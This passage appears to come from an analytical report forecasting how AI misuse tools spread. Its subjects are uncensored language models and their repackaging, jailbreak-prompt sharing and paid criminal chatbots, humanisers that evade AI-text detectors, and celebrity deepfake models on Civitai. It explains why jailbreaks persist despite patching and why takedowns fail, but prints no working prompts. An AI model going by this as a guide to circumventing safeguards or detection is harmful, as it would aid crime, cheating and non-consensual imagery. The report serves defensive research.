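The number of applications built on uncensored models began growing faster months before the jump in originals, so the jump can't have caused that growth. 10a Labs points to easier installation instead. By mid-2025 developers could install many models with a single command from a general-purpose registry, a library of ready-to-run models separate from Hugging Face. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention the registry, while only 14% mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. So the download totals above probably miss the main way these applications get their models.

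Developers' choices support this explanation. One family of uncensored models, available in the registry by default, powers 499 of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs counted. Other people repackaged one maker's models about 1,800 times, more than any other maker's, but those models power only 109 of the applications. Developers evidently favoured models that were easy to install over those with the most repackaged versions, though this doesn't prove that easier installation caused the growth.

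The growth may also have had little to do with censorship. Lambert and Brand found that cumulative downloads of leading open models rose sixfold in the year to March 2026, to 2.04 billion. Monthly output of uncensored applications grew about five- or sixfold over a somewhat longer period. A running total and a monthly rate aren't directly comparable, but these applications could have grown along with everything else people build on open models. To rule that out, someone would have to count new applications built on ordinary models in the same way.

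The number of applications is as uncertain as the number of models. Lin and colleagues found only 229 applications on GitHub, while 10a Labs found 1,643. Much of the difference may be because 10a Labs counted later. If developers kept up their late-2025 rate of 140 to 188 new applications a month into 2026, 700 to 940 of the 1,643 would date from the five months starting in October 2025, too recent for Lin and colleagues to have found.

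The two studies also define these applications differently. In Lin and colleagues' study, two people checked every application and kept only those that ran on an uncensored model. 10a Labs also included applications that recommend one. It classed 25% of its applications as explicitly malicious, while Lin and colleagues put 14 of their 229 (6%) in that category. A forecast of malicious applications would start from a base about four times as high if it used 10a Labs' share instead of Lin and colleagues'.

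Most of these applications probably have few users. The 1,643 applications have about 11,600 bookmarks in total, an average of seven each, and 37% of the bookmarks belong to the 109 applications that use models from the maker whose models are repackaged most. Doubling the number of applications could therefore add very little use.

The number of repackaged copies is another hint that demand did not keep up with the surge in originals. Some repackagers compress models at users' request, so the number of copies should follow demand more closely than the number of originals does. At the peak, there were between 879 and 1,077 uploads a month, and at least 338 of them were originals. That is at most 2.2 other uploads for each original, compared with an average of 2.4 copies for each original over the whole period. This is only weak evidence, because newer models had also had less time to attract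 copies.

A defender who watched only the supply of originals would have been alarmed in November. By then, applications had been accelerating for months, and it was too early to tell whether anyone would use the new models.

### Why removal rarely works

A hosting site can take down only its own copies of an uncensored model, and new ones appear quickly. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article about terrorists' use of AI, people have removed the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of release, and the altered versions circulate on the same public sites as the originals.

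Repackaging makes these versions harder to remove, because taking down the original leaves the copies in place. Each original has an average of 2.4 copies, usually in other people's accounts. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 makers and 1,011 repackagers, and only 24% of the makers also repackage. Commercial models are repackaged too. After one company commissioned an uncensored model for its paid service, 73 repackaged versions of it followed.

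Lin and colleagues searched five other hosting platforms and found copies of 3,826 (33%) of the 11,598 models they had counted on Hugging Face. If Hugging Face deleted all 11,598, those copies would still be available, though on sites that far fewer people use.

The number of copies per model varies widely around the average of 2.4. The 192 originals from the most repackaged maker have about nine copies each, and everyone else's have about two. Since popular models attract more requests, many obscure ones probably have no copies, and deleting those would work unless somebody had kept the file. Removal is therefore least effective against the most popular models.

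Three accounts produced 52% of all the copies, which makes repackagers look like a better target than makers. 10a Labs calls repackaging the narrowest point in the supply chain. But if Hugging Face closed all three accounts, 3,959 copies would remain, an average of 1.1 for each original. One of the three hosts more than 26,000 models, of which only 364 are repackaged uncensored models in this count, so closing it would mostly remove ordinary ones. Another, which had 936 copies, has already vanished, but its models still circulate.

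New repackagers could also take over, since much of the work is automated. Closing the three accounts would be most effective if their users depended on them and had nowhere else to make requests. Nobody has measured how quickly others would replace them. The disappearance of the account with 936 copies would be a good natural experiment if someone compared the number of new copies before and after.

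It is also unclear how much the compressed copies matter to users. In Sokhansanj's data, they make up 47.5% of the repositories but receive only 10.1% of the downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that compressed models receive about 4% of downloads across the whole site. On those figures, most downloads are of full-sized versions, so removing those would have more effect than the number of compressed copies suggests.

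But Sokhansanj's 10.1% is probably too low. A single account received 21.5% of all downloads in the same data, and 10a Labs identifies that account as the largest repackager. Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels and counted unlabeled repositories as uncompressed, so the analysis probably misclassified many copies. Neither figure includes downloads from the separate registry, which most of the applications seem to use.

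Hugging Face has not tried to remove uncensored models on a large scale. Its content policy bans models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model without refusals is not necessarily designed for either purpose. In early October 2026 the site took down an altered model that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks. A month later, Stokel-Walker found that other models advertised for the same purpose and several altered models by the same maker were still available. The company did not explain why it had removed only that one.

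## Jailbreak prompts and paid jailbreak services

A jailbreak prompt for a hosted chatbot can stop working overnight because the developer can change the model. Use of jailbreaks can therefore collapse while many people still want them, then recover when somebody posts a replacement prompt.

### Prompts shared in ChatGPT's first year

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed record of how these prompts spread, but it is now three years old. It covers 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023, taken from Reddit, the chat platform Discord, three websites that collect prompts, and two public data sets. Shen and colleagues counted 1,405 (9.3%) as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way.

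Nearly four in five of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak did so only once. But 28 accounts (3.5%) kept posting for more than 100 days and shared about nine jailbreaks each, together contributing roughly 18% of the prompts. These figures don't count people who copied a prompt without posting one. One Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaks had 13,500 members, but only 183 accounts posted the jailbreaks collected from it.

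Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks by similarity of wording into 131 clusters of prompts, which they call "communities". About nine in ten clusters had fewer than nine prompts. These small clusters lasted 42 days on average and typically came from two accounts, compared with 208 days and 24 accounts for the larger ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that people keep sharing and adapting the prompts that work. That is plausible, but part of the link between size and duration is arithmetic, because a cluster with one prompt has almost no duration and each new prompt can only extend it. The figures also understate how long some of the largest clusters lasted, because five of the top eleven were still gaining prompts in the last six weeks of the data.

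Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of each month's new jailbreaks. From September, websites supplied more than 75%. This shift came from a single site, the only one of the three websites still adding prompts to the data by then, so it does not show a general move from forums to prompt-collection sites. Users of that site had begun to package a prompt and a model together as a ready-made chatbot.

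A forecaster who watched only the websites would have seen jailbreaks an average of 23 days after they appeared on Reddit or Discord. One cluster took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, apparently because its members had asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, for fear of detection.

Shen and colleagues also tested 55 jailbreak prompts from the eleven largest clusters. Five of them succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of the five had been online for over 240 days. The tests used versions of the models from March 2023, so that prompt may not have worked for all of that time. On the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released that November, 39 of the 55 prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time.

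Nobody seems to have repeated this count for later years. The closest update is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), which draws on 97,895 threads from cybercrime forums between November 2022 and December 2025. Forum users reported early successes with jailbreaks, but after late 2024 they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. That lifespan is a rough figure because Hughes and colleagues read posts and did not test prompts.

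The 240 days measure how long a prompt stayed online, and the week measures how long one kept working, so comparing them doesn't show that jailbreaks have become shorter-lived. Old prompts still stay online for years. Stevens reports in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* that the security company Bitsight, in research covering July 2025 to July 2026, found a forum advertisement for a ChatGPT jailbreak that had been active since 2023.

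### One prompt and the whole supply

Unlike a product, a jailbreak prompt usually stops spreading when the developer patches the model, however many users it has by then. Suppose a prompt has ten users on the day somebody posts it and the number doubles every two days. If the developer blocks it after one week, it will have reached about 113 users. After two weeks it will have reached 1,280, and after four weeks about 164,000, if that many people want it.

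The epidemic equation, in which users can quit, therefore suits a single prompt better than the Bass model, if the forecaster adds a patch date on which recruitment stops and nearly everyone quits. Most of the uncertainty is in the patch date. In the example, a week's delay makes the peak eleven times as high. A popular prompt is easier for the developer to notice, so the fastest-growing prompts may be patched soonest.

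The whole supply of jailbreaks needs a different model, one of arrivals and removals. If a new jailbreaks appear each month and each works for an average of L months, then the average number working at any time is

W = aL

If they also appear at random moments and stop working independently of one another, none works for a fraction e^(−aL) of the time. The following numbers are invented except for the seven-day lifetime, which is at the upper end of what forum users reported to one another.

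| New jailbreaks a month | Days each one works | Average number working | Share of the time with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 10 | Under 0.01% |
| 10 | 7 | 2.3 | 10% |
| 10 | 3 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 2 | 7 | 0.5 | 63% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.2 | 82% |

In the second row, every jailbreak fails within about a week, but someone who keeps up with new ones can still get past the control 90% of the time. A developer could therefore patch each prompt promptly and see no lasting fall in use. Faster patching and fewer discoveries help equally in this model, because the result depends only on the product of a and L.

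Real jailbreaks don't fail independently. OpenAI's November 2023 update disabled most of the tested prompts, and shared failures leave longer gaps than the table implies. But the prompts were easy to replace at the time. When Shen and colleagues made small changes to the most effective ones, the success rate on the updated model rose from 48% to as much as 86%. A patch that stops one wording may therefore remove a prompt from the count while close variants still work.

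A Bass curve might still describe the number of people who have ever used any jailbreak, since that total can't fall and doesn't depend on a particular prompt. Testing this would require developers to publish how many of their users attempt jailbreaks each month. Counts of forum posts can't replace those figures because most users never post.

### Talk, sales and services that work

Some people sell access to a jailbroken or uncensored model instead of sharing a prompt. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied this trade in 2023. They collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums and found 25 that advertised a language model for crime, covering 14 services.

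Lin and colleagues obtained nine of these services, two of them as free samples, and paid three other sellers who delivered nothing. One of those three ran the best-known service of the time, whose two cryptocurrency addresses received $28,325 in under two months. At least some of that money came from buyers who got no product, and other customers also reported paying and receiving nothing.

The number of customers can't be inferred from the 84 payments either, because 57 of them averaged about $27, well below the advertised price of €109 a month. Those 57 could have been discounted sales, part payments or something else.

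By March 2024, 24 of the 25 listings were still up, but only four of the nine services that Lin and colleagues had obtained still worked, so counting listings would have suggested that the market had hardly changed. Three of the five failed services stopped working at once, regardless of their popularity, when OpenAI retired the old models behind them on 4 January 2024.

Free versions probably had far more users. Lin and colleagues found 198 free chatbots on two public hosting platforms that would write malicious code, phishing emails or scam web pages. They included a chatbot if it gave at least one usable answer in three tries at a malicious request. The 73 on one platform had about 774,000 uses in total, an average of about 10,600 each. That figure counts uses, not people, and many of the users may not have wanted help with crime.

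The number of paid listings rose from two to 12 in July and August 2023. Hughes and colleagues found that talk of such services has declined since early 2024, though a forecaster might have taken the 2023 rise for the start of an S-curve. Forum users mostly asked for free access or speculated about what the services might do, and Hughes and colleagues saw no significant evidence that the services helped beginners. People who claimed to have developed one of the services wrote that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT and that anyone could get the same results with a well-known jailbreak.

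Criminals who succeed have reason to keep quiet, so an absence of success stories is weak evidence by itself. Hughes and colleagues respond that sellers would want to advertise real gains, and that forum users do share successes where AI has changed their business, such as in manipulating search rankings. Their argument is strongest for services sold openly to beginners and weaker for a skilled group that builds a tool for its own use.

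Sellers were still offering subscriptions in 2025, when the news site The Record reported prices of €60 to €100 a month. That is roughly what many services had charged in 2023, though stable asking prices don't show that anyone is buying. Researchers at the security company Cato found that the new services adapted existing models instead of using purpose-built ones.

Sellers now offer a wider variety of products. ReliaQuest, another security company, describes a market in jailbreak prompts, discounted accounts for mainstream chatbots, subscriptions to criminal chatbots and lists of uncensored models. Rapid7, a competitor, also describes an ecosystem rather than a single kind of product. Both companies sell protection against cybercrime, so they have an incentive to make the threat look large, and neither description includes the number of buyers. Because the market is varied, a decline in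 one product, such as the criminal chatbots of 2023, may not mean that the whole market is shrinking.

Research by Open Measures, a company that tracks fringe platforms, suggests that people now discover jailbreaks on the message board 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram, according to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*. The researcher Ryan Aliapoulios adds that X serves as a gateway to the other platforms, but calls this a subjective interpretation. If the pattern holds, activity on Discord should precede sales on Telegram, as it preceded publication on websites in 2023. Testing that would require dated counts from each platform.

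Claims that a model has been jailbroken can spread within a day of its release, whether or not they are true. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* reports discussions of alleged jailbreaks for two models that Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, including a forum announcement dated 10 June. One of them, Claude Fable 5, was among the models that withstood FAR.AI's testing for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published seven weeks later. FAR.AI was looking for jailbreaks that gave reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, so one that worked for milder requests could still have existed. But a forecaster who counted the forum discussions as adoption would have had no evidence that a working jailbreak existed.

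Developers can see how their models are actually used, but their published reports cover detected misuse in general, not jailbreak use specifically. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a cluster of banned ChatGPT accounts linked to a Russian network, which used them to translate and write social media posts. A chatbot will usually do both without a jailbreak, so the number of banned accounts includes an unknown share that involved no evasion tool.

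### The rising cost of discovery

AISI's comparison of a ten-minute jailbreak with a seven-hour one covers only requests related to biological weapons, one of the areas that developers defend most heavily. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives figures for other cases. Jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful ones. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

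Models don't automatically become harder to jailbreak as they improve. AISI compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attack and found that the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the gains in resistance to companies' spending on safeguards, and adds that attackers have become more sophisticated each time defences have improved. A company's future spending on defences is therefore more useful for forecasting the cost of a jailbreak than the capability of its next model.

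Expert hours may also be becoming a less useful measure of safeguards. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation could reduce the hours of human work needed even as safeguards improve, which would make the cost in money a better measure. By cost, the weakest models in FAR.AI's test were Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two that broke for under $300.

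Because people can copy published jailbreaks, making jailbreaks harder to find affects most users only by reducing the number of new ones. Suppose that people looking for jailbreaks spend 70 expert hours a month on a model and publish everything they find. They would find 420 a month if each took ten minutes, but only ten if each took seven hours. If each jailbreak works for a week, the average number working at any time falls from 98 to 2.3, which is the second row of the table above. Ordinary users would still have a working jailbreak 90% of the time, even though each one takes 42 times as long to find.

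People would probably search less than before, although the example assumes that they search just as hard. Most of the accounts that shared jailbreaks in 2023 did so only once, which suggests that they belonged to amateurs, and few amateurs will spend seven hours on an attack that may fail. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than an expert. If total effort fell by four fifths, people would find two new jailbreaks a month, and ordinary users would have none available 63% of the time. Adoption could therefore change little through most of a steep rise in the time needed to find a jailbreak, then drop quickly once discoveries become too rare to replace the jailbreaks that developers block.

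As jailbreaks become harder to find, people also have more reason to keep them private. Publishing a jailbreak makes a patch more likely, and losing one matters more when replacing it takes a day instead of ten minutes. More jailbreaks might then stay in private groups, as the Discord cluster did for months in 2023, or be sold. Each would have fewer users but might last longer. That would fit complaints on cybercrime forums that working methods are hard to find, although better safeguards alone would produce the same complaints.

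Users can also switch to a model that is easier to jailbreak. Many forum users told one another that DeepSeek's models had weaker safeguards than American ones, and Hughes and colleagues found that discussion moved towards jailbreaks for open-weight models, which developers can't patch. Those models were slower and generally much less useful. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards do make it harder for beginners to use AI for cybercrime on a large scale. But a developer who measures jailbreak use only on its own chatbot would see the same decline whether users had given up or switched to another model.

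## Tools that disguise AI-written text

Universities had AI detectors within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and at least one had switched its detector off by August 2023. Humanisers, which disguise AI-written text, developed alongside the detectors. The use of humanisers is poorly documented, but universities have published when and why they gave up detectors, so we can check whether a forecast of humaniser adoption would have predicted those decisions.

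### Detectors and humanisers since 2023

Sellers of academic-integrity software added AI detection within a few months of ChatGPT's release (Moorhouse and Jia, *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy*, 2026). Turnitin, the market leader, launched its detector in April 2023 (Turnitin, 2026). Vanderbilt University disabled it that August, estimating that it could have wrongly labelled around 750 of the 75,000 papers submitted in 2022 as AI-written (Token Runner, *Detectors Out*, 2026).

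The first humanisers are harder to date. Statvoo (2026), a website-analysis service, gives 28 September 2023 as the registration date of one humaniser's domain, but others may be older. In June 2026, *Triospect* (2026), a paper on detection, listed 16 commercial humanisers as examples. Three pairs share a web address, so the list may include only 13 separate services, though the shared addresses could be mistakes.

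Detector makers responded with features such as Turnitin's 2025 tool for finding humanised text. Tests disagree on how well detectors now work. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) ran AI-written versions of published abstracts through one humaniser, and two leading detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, each missed more than 96% of the humanised abstracts. A journalist tried several humanisers for Tech & Learning's *AI Humanizers* and found that they fooled formal detectors only some of the time. Both results could be right, since they depend on the humaniser, the detector and the kind of text. They may also date quickly, because detectors' effectiveness often changes in much less than a semester, according to an evidence review by the University of Kentucky.

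Humanisers also introduce errors. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) examined 363 outputs from 11 commercial humanisers and found that every tool altered facts or quotations in a large share of documents, mostly by rewording quotations. A student who gets past a detector can therefore still hand in an essay with a misquotation, which a lecturer can find by checking the source.

Some teachers now check a document's editing history instead of a detector score. Sellers already offer "autotypers" to fake that history, according to The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times.

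### How many people use humanisers

There seems to be no reliable count of humaniser users. The best public figures are visit estimates from a directory of AI tools. In December 2025, the third most visited humaniser had about 2.9 million visits and the thirteenth had about 85,000, so the number of sites is a poor measure of use.

Visits overstate the number of people. The 2.9 million visits came from about 1.6 million unique visitors, and one person may use several tools, according to the directory's notes on its method. The four humanisers with figures for that month had about 2.2 million unique visitors together. Turnitin serves 71 million students, according to Carrillo (2026) in *Turnitin user agreement changes postponed after Higher Education sector backlash*. Even if the 2.2 million visitors were all different students, they would equal only about 3% of that number. But these figures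 exclude the two most visited humanisers, so total use could be much higher.

Surveys mostly cover AI use or cheating in general. In a spring 2024 survey of more than 95,000 students at 20 US public research universities, about two-thirds had used AI for classwork, and 9% of those users said they had cheated with it, the Miami Herald reports. The lead researcher has newer data showing that AI use has reached 80%, but did not ask about cheating this time. Even the largest survey therefore has only one estimate of cheating and none of humaniser use, so it can't show how either is changing.

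Turnitin's data look more like an adoption curve. Since October 2025, its detector has rated about 15% of essays as more than 80% AI-written, up from 3% in April 2023. But the two figures come from different versions of the detector, so some of the rise may reflect better detection. Neither figure would include essays humanised well enough to evade the detector.

Honest students also use these tools because they fear false accusations. Many pay $10 to $20 a month for premium apps that check their work and help them rewrite passages a detector might flag, according to The Star. In *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, 31.9% of students' posts discussed detectors, compared with 20.4% of teachers'. One student in a UK survey reported by The Decoder described "constant worry" about being flagged despite never having used AI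 for an assignment.

Humaniser use does not reliably indicate rule-breaking, because honest students also use these tools to protect themselves. Suppose that 100 students in a year group of 1,000 cheat with AI, and 30 of them use a humaniser. If only 10% of the honest students use one too, that is another 90 users, and three-quarters of all users are honest. These proportions are invented, but honest students can easily outnumber cheats among the users because there are more honest students overall. If a university bought a stricter detector, humaniser use could also rise without any increase in cheating.

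### When the end of term looks like saturation

Between November and December 2025, estimated visits fell by 27.5% at the third-ranked humaniser, 28% at the eighth, and 23% at both the ninth and thirteenth, probably because the academic term ended.

A hypothetical humaniser shows how far a fall of that size can distort a Bass curve. It launches in September and gains 100,000 new users that month, 150,000 in October, 200,000 in November and 27% fewer than that in December. The right-hand column shows the results of fitting the Bass model in a standard way, by regressing each month's new users on the running total and its square.

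| Month | New users | Bass fit |
|---|---|---|
| September | 100,000 | 97,000 |
| October | 150,000 | 157,000 |
| November | 200,000 | 195,000 |
| December | 146,000 | 147,000 |
| January | Not yet known | 41,000 |

The curve is within 5% of every observation, but its forecast could be far too low. It puts saturation at about 638,000 users, of whom 596,000 have already adopted, and predicts almost no new users after January. If the spring term repeats the autumn, the total will reach 1.19 million, nearly twice the predicted maximum. Fits to partial data already tend to put saturation too close to the last observed total, and the holiday slowdown makes that estimate look more plausible.

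Comparing December with the previous December would solve the problem, but only for a tool more than a year old. A forecaster can compare a newer tool with its competitors. The similar falls in visits at all four sites suggest a shared cause rather than four separate products reaching their limits. All four also dropped between 37 and 117 places in the directory's ranking of AI tools, so they lost more visits than most AI tools did over the holidays. That fits the academic calendar, but a shrinking market for humanisers would look the same until students returned in January.

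### The rise and fall of "delve"

People can disguise AI-written text by editing it by hand. In an early test cited by Fortune, 14 detectors mistook about 20% of AI-written texts for human writing. The share rose to 52% when someone had edited the text by hand and to 71% when a program had paraphrased it, so hand editing produced more than half the increase that the program did. Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students 'believe AI-assisted work will go undetected'* reports a YouGov survey in which 12% to 13% of students said they generate text with AI and then edit it. None of them would appear in a count of humaniser users, and many may be editing to improve the text rather than to hide its origin.

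Academic papers provide a better record of people removing signs of AI. In early 2024, several studies publicised words that chatbots overuse. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) tracked such words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million papers on the preprint site arXiv. "Delve" and "intricate" started becoming rarer in April 2024, within weeks of the publicity, while "significant" kept becoming more common.

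Other researchers had attributed the fall to a new OpenAI model, GPT-4o. Geng and Trotta reply that use of the words fell too early for GPT-4o to be the cause, since it came out in May. Their argument is convincing for the start of the decline but not for the rest, because later models may use these words less.

The decline also appears in full articles. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI for 80 words and phrases. Studies had named all the words in this table by April 2024:

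| Share of articles containing the word | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| meticulous | 0.4% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| showcasing | 0.2% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| intricate | 1.6% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| pivotal | 4.5% | 17.9% | 18.0% |
| innovative | 9.4% | 19.1% | 20.7% |
| crucial | 30.0% | 59.5% | 60.6% |

The words whose use fell had all been rare before ChatGPT, while those that held steady or rose had been more common. This fits deliberate avoidance, because a reader may well notice "delve" but is unlikely to suspect an author for writing "crucial". Publicity may matter too, since the studies that named "intricate" had at least five times as many citations as the one that named "crucial". But the most-cited study also named "innovative", which kept rising, so publicity alone was not enough to make a word's use fall.

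AI writing seems to have kept growing after 2024, but a forecaster who measured it by "delve" would have concluded that it was declining, because use of that word peaked in 2024 and then fell by more than half. "Underscores" appeared in 15.6% of MDPI articles in 2024 and 22.8% in 2025. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), which covers 1.8 million articles, found that from March 2023 to December 2025, AI-typical words appeared on average 81.8% more often than earlier trends implied.

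Researchers have responded by counting different words. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) deliberately uses words whose frequency seems unaffected by publicity. This works until authors learn about the new list, so an adoption curve built from marker words needs regular checks against words that nobody has publicised.

These authors were not necessarily evading a rule. Thelwall and Kousha welcome the use of AI for translating and polishing papers, and some authors may have grown tired of "delve". Still, many people changed their writing within weeks, without using a product whose downloads or visits could be counted. Students who hear that a word suggests AI use could presumably do the same.

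### Why universities gave up detectors

*Catching the wrong students* (2026), from the UK higher-education think tank HEPI, dates the decisions of UCLA and UC San Diego to 2024. More decisions followed from September 2025. The table draws on statements from the University of Waterloo, Curtin University and Arcadia University, and on the Washington State memo by Davis. Its information on the South African universities comes from Mashabane's *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (2026).

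| University | Detector off from | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Waterloo | September 2025 | Unreliability, bias against students whose first language is not English |
| Cape Town | October 2025 | Doubts about reliability |
| Stellenbosch | End of 2025 | Doubts about reliability |
| Curtin | January 2026 | Trust, clarity and better assessment |
| Washington State | February 2026 | False positives, distress among accused students |
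| Arcadia | June 2026 | New contract terms |
| Free State | July 2026 | Inaccuracy, given how serious an accusation is |

False accusations are the most prominent of these reasons. Even one can badly harm a student, and the university has to deal with the complaints. At Washington State, the number of students saying they had been wrongly accused helped persuade the administration, according to the WSU Faculty Senate.

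The errors are harder to defend because they affect some writers more than others. Fortune cites research in which detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of texts by non-native English writers. That research tested early detectors, so the figure probably overstates the problem today. Universities still take the concern seriously, though, and Boise State University's *AI Detection Tools and Position Statement* lists bias alongside unreliability and damage to relationships with students.

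Successful evasion is much less prominent. A teaching adviser at Stellenbosch came closest to raising it when she warned of an "enforcement illusion", the belief that detection can control AI use when its power to do so is limited. Her criticism applies as much to students who edit by hand or use AI in ways no detector can recognise as it does to humanisers.

Workload can be a reason to keep a detector or to drop it. Lecturers at Washington State worried that they would have more work without the detector, since some had used its scores to decide which essays to check more closely. But many institutions have seen a sharp increase in misconduct cases, much of it related to AI, according to The Star. That could overload a misconduct office, as in the enforcement models, though the universities in the table did not give a backlog of cases as a main reason.

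HEPI wrote in July 2026 that UK universities had not followed those abroad in dropping detectors. *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that by October, Southampton, Newcastle and Westminster had decided to leave Turnitin altogether. Southampton and Newcastle objected to proposed contract terms that could allow Turnitin to use students' work for AI purposes. Turnitin says it does not train generative models on student work, though it does train its detector on it. Westminster cited the risk of false positives, the confusion of running several submission systems, and the declining value of plagiarism checks when students can generate original text.

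Turnitin's proposed terms affected almost all UK universities at once, because 98% of them use Turnitin, according to a figure quoted by Carrillo. The company postponed the change until at least September 2027, but in November Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026) reported that University College London would phase out a Turnitin submission and marking tool anyway. A postponement may not reassure a university that has to choose its software a year ahead.

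### The case for keeping detectors

Many institutions still use detectors. North-West University in South Africa told Mashabane that its tools are over 98% accurate, have a false-positive rate below 1%, and are useful as a first indicator. Fresno State has run a pilot with detection on by default, but tells lecturers to treat a report as a starting point and talk to the student. Defenders can fairly object that critics often attack a practice that is already forbidden. Washington State, for example, had a rule against relying on a detector score alone, though not everyone followed it.

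Detectors may also have improved. A lecturer writes in *Banning student AI use will let original thinking flourish again* (Times Higher Education) that they have progressed rapidly in recent months but are still inadequate. *Humanized but Still True?* tested five detectors, however, and only one had better than an 80% chance of ranking a random AI-styled rewrite as more machine-like than a random human text. The five included older research methods, so the result is weak evidence about the best commercial products.

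Even a detector that matches North-West's figures becomes less useful as humanisers spread. Suppose 1,500 of 10,000 essays are AI-written, and the detector flags 1% of human essays, 92% of ordinary AI essays and 4% of humanised ones. Without humanisers, it classifies about 98% of the essays correctly.

| AI essays that are humanised | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
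| None | 1,380 | 85 | 6% |
| 50% | 720 | 85 | 11% |
| 90% | 192 | 85 | 31% |
| All | 60 | 85 | 59% |

The detector wrongly flags honest students no more often in the last row than in the first, but its flags go from almost certainly right to more likely wrong than right. Most of that decline comes at high rates of humaniser use. When half of the cheats use humanisers, the detector misses about half of the AI essays, but a lecturer might not notice any change in how often its flags are right. When 90% use them, nearly a third of the flags are false.

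This is the most plausible way for humaniser adoption to lead to withdrawal, but the available evidence can't show that it happened. About a third of Washington State's AI hearings ended in "not responsible", which is close to the 31% in the table, but a lack of other evidence doesn't establish that those students wrote the essays themselves.

An adoption forecast would not have predicted when Washington State or other universities made their decisions. Vanderbilt acted in August 2023, when the detector was four months old, and false positives were already reason enough. Several British universities acted after a supplier proposed new terms. North-West was still defending its detector in June 2026, although its students could by then choose from at least a dozen humanisers.

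## Image models modified to make sexual deepfakes

Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models, opened in November 2022, and within the month a user had posted a model for imitating a celebrity. By December 2024 the site had 34,439 such models. In May 2025 it banned all models of real people, and users copied some of the files to other sites. The ban is a useful natural experiment in what happens to a tool when its main supplier stops offering it.

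Companies such as OpenAI and Google block requests to show a real person naked, though people can get around these blocks (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). Someone who runs an open-weight image model at home doesn't have to use a filter. People usually make such a model imitate a particular person by training a small add-on file on photographs of that person, which takes as little as 15 minutes on a consumer computer.

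### Counting models of real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, three Oxford researchers used public records to count every Civitai model that its maker had tagged "Celebrity", and found 34,439. These models had 14.9 million downloads, and 97 of the 100 most downloaded imitated women. The researchers also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models from two popular families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged that 2,083 of these imitated identifiable people, 96% of them women.

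Nobody knows how many of the models were used to make sexual images. Makers tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and at most 0.4% "nude" or "nsfw". The true share is probably much higher, because Civitai allowed models of real people but banned sexual images of them, which gave makers a reason to avoid those tags. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any images to check.

Downloads were less concentrated than those of uncensored language models. The hundred most downloaded celebrity models had 1.43 million downloads, or 9.6% of the total, so deleting them would have left up the models that accounted for the other 90%. The models came from 2,804 accounts, about half of which had posted only one, though one account had posted 975.

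Uploads averaged about 1,325 a month over the whole period and reached almost 2,400 in December 2024. They jumped in August 2024, when the Flux model came out, which looks like another common shock. By December, 44.3% of the Flux add-ons on Civitai imitated identifiable people.

A simple forecast would have worked quite well for the next few months. Adding 2,400 models a month from January to May 2025 gives about 46,000, and Civitai deleted at least 50,000 after its ban, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The match is rough because the two counts use different definitions of these models. The second count relies on data from Wagner and Cetinic, whose 2025 paper *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* had earlier found that 33,804 of 221,304 Civitai files (15%) were marked as imitating real people. But extending the upload figures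 could not have predicted that the site would delete all of these models in May.

### What moved after Civitai's ban

On 23 April 2025 Civitai tightened its content rules under pressure from payment processors. It also stopped makers from earning money from content that showed real people and made that content harder to find (404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). These steps did not satisfy the card processor, which cut the site off from 23 May (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). That same month Civitai banned models of real people, citing payment processors and new legislation (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*).

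Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, and 404 Media found over 5,000 of them, or about a tenth, re-uploaded to Hugging Face. Both numbers are minimums, so the true share could be higher or lower. The 5,000 excludes copies on other sites and private computers, and hundreds of people in a Discord channel were still finding and re-uploading models when the article appeared.

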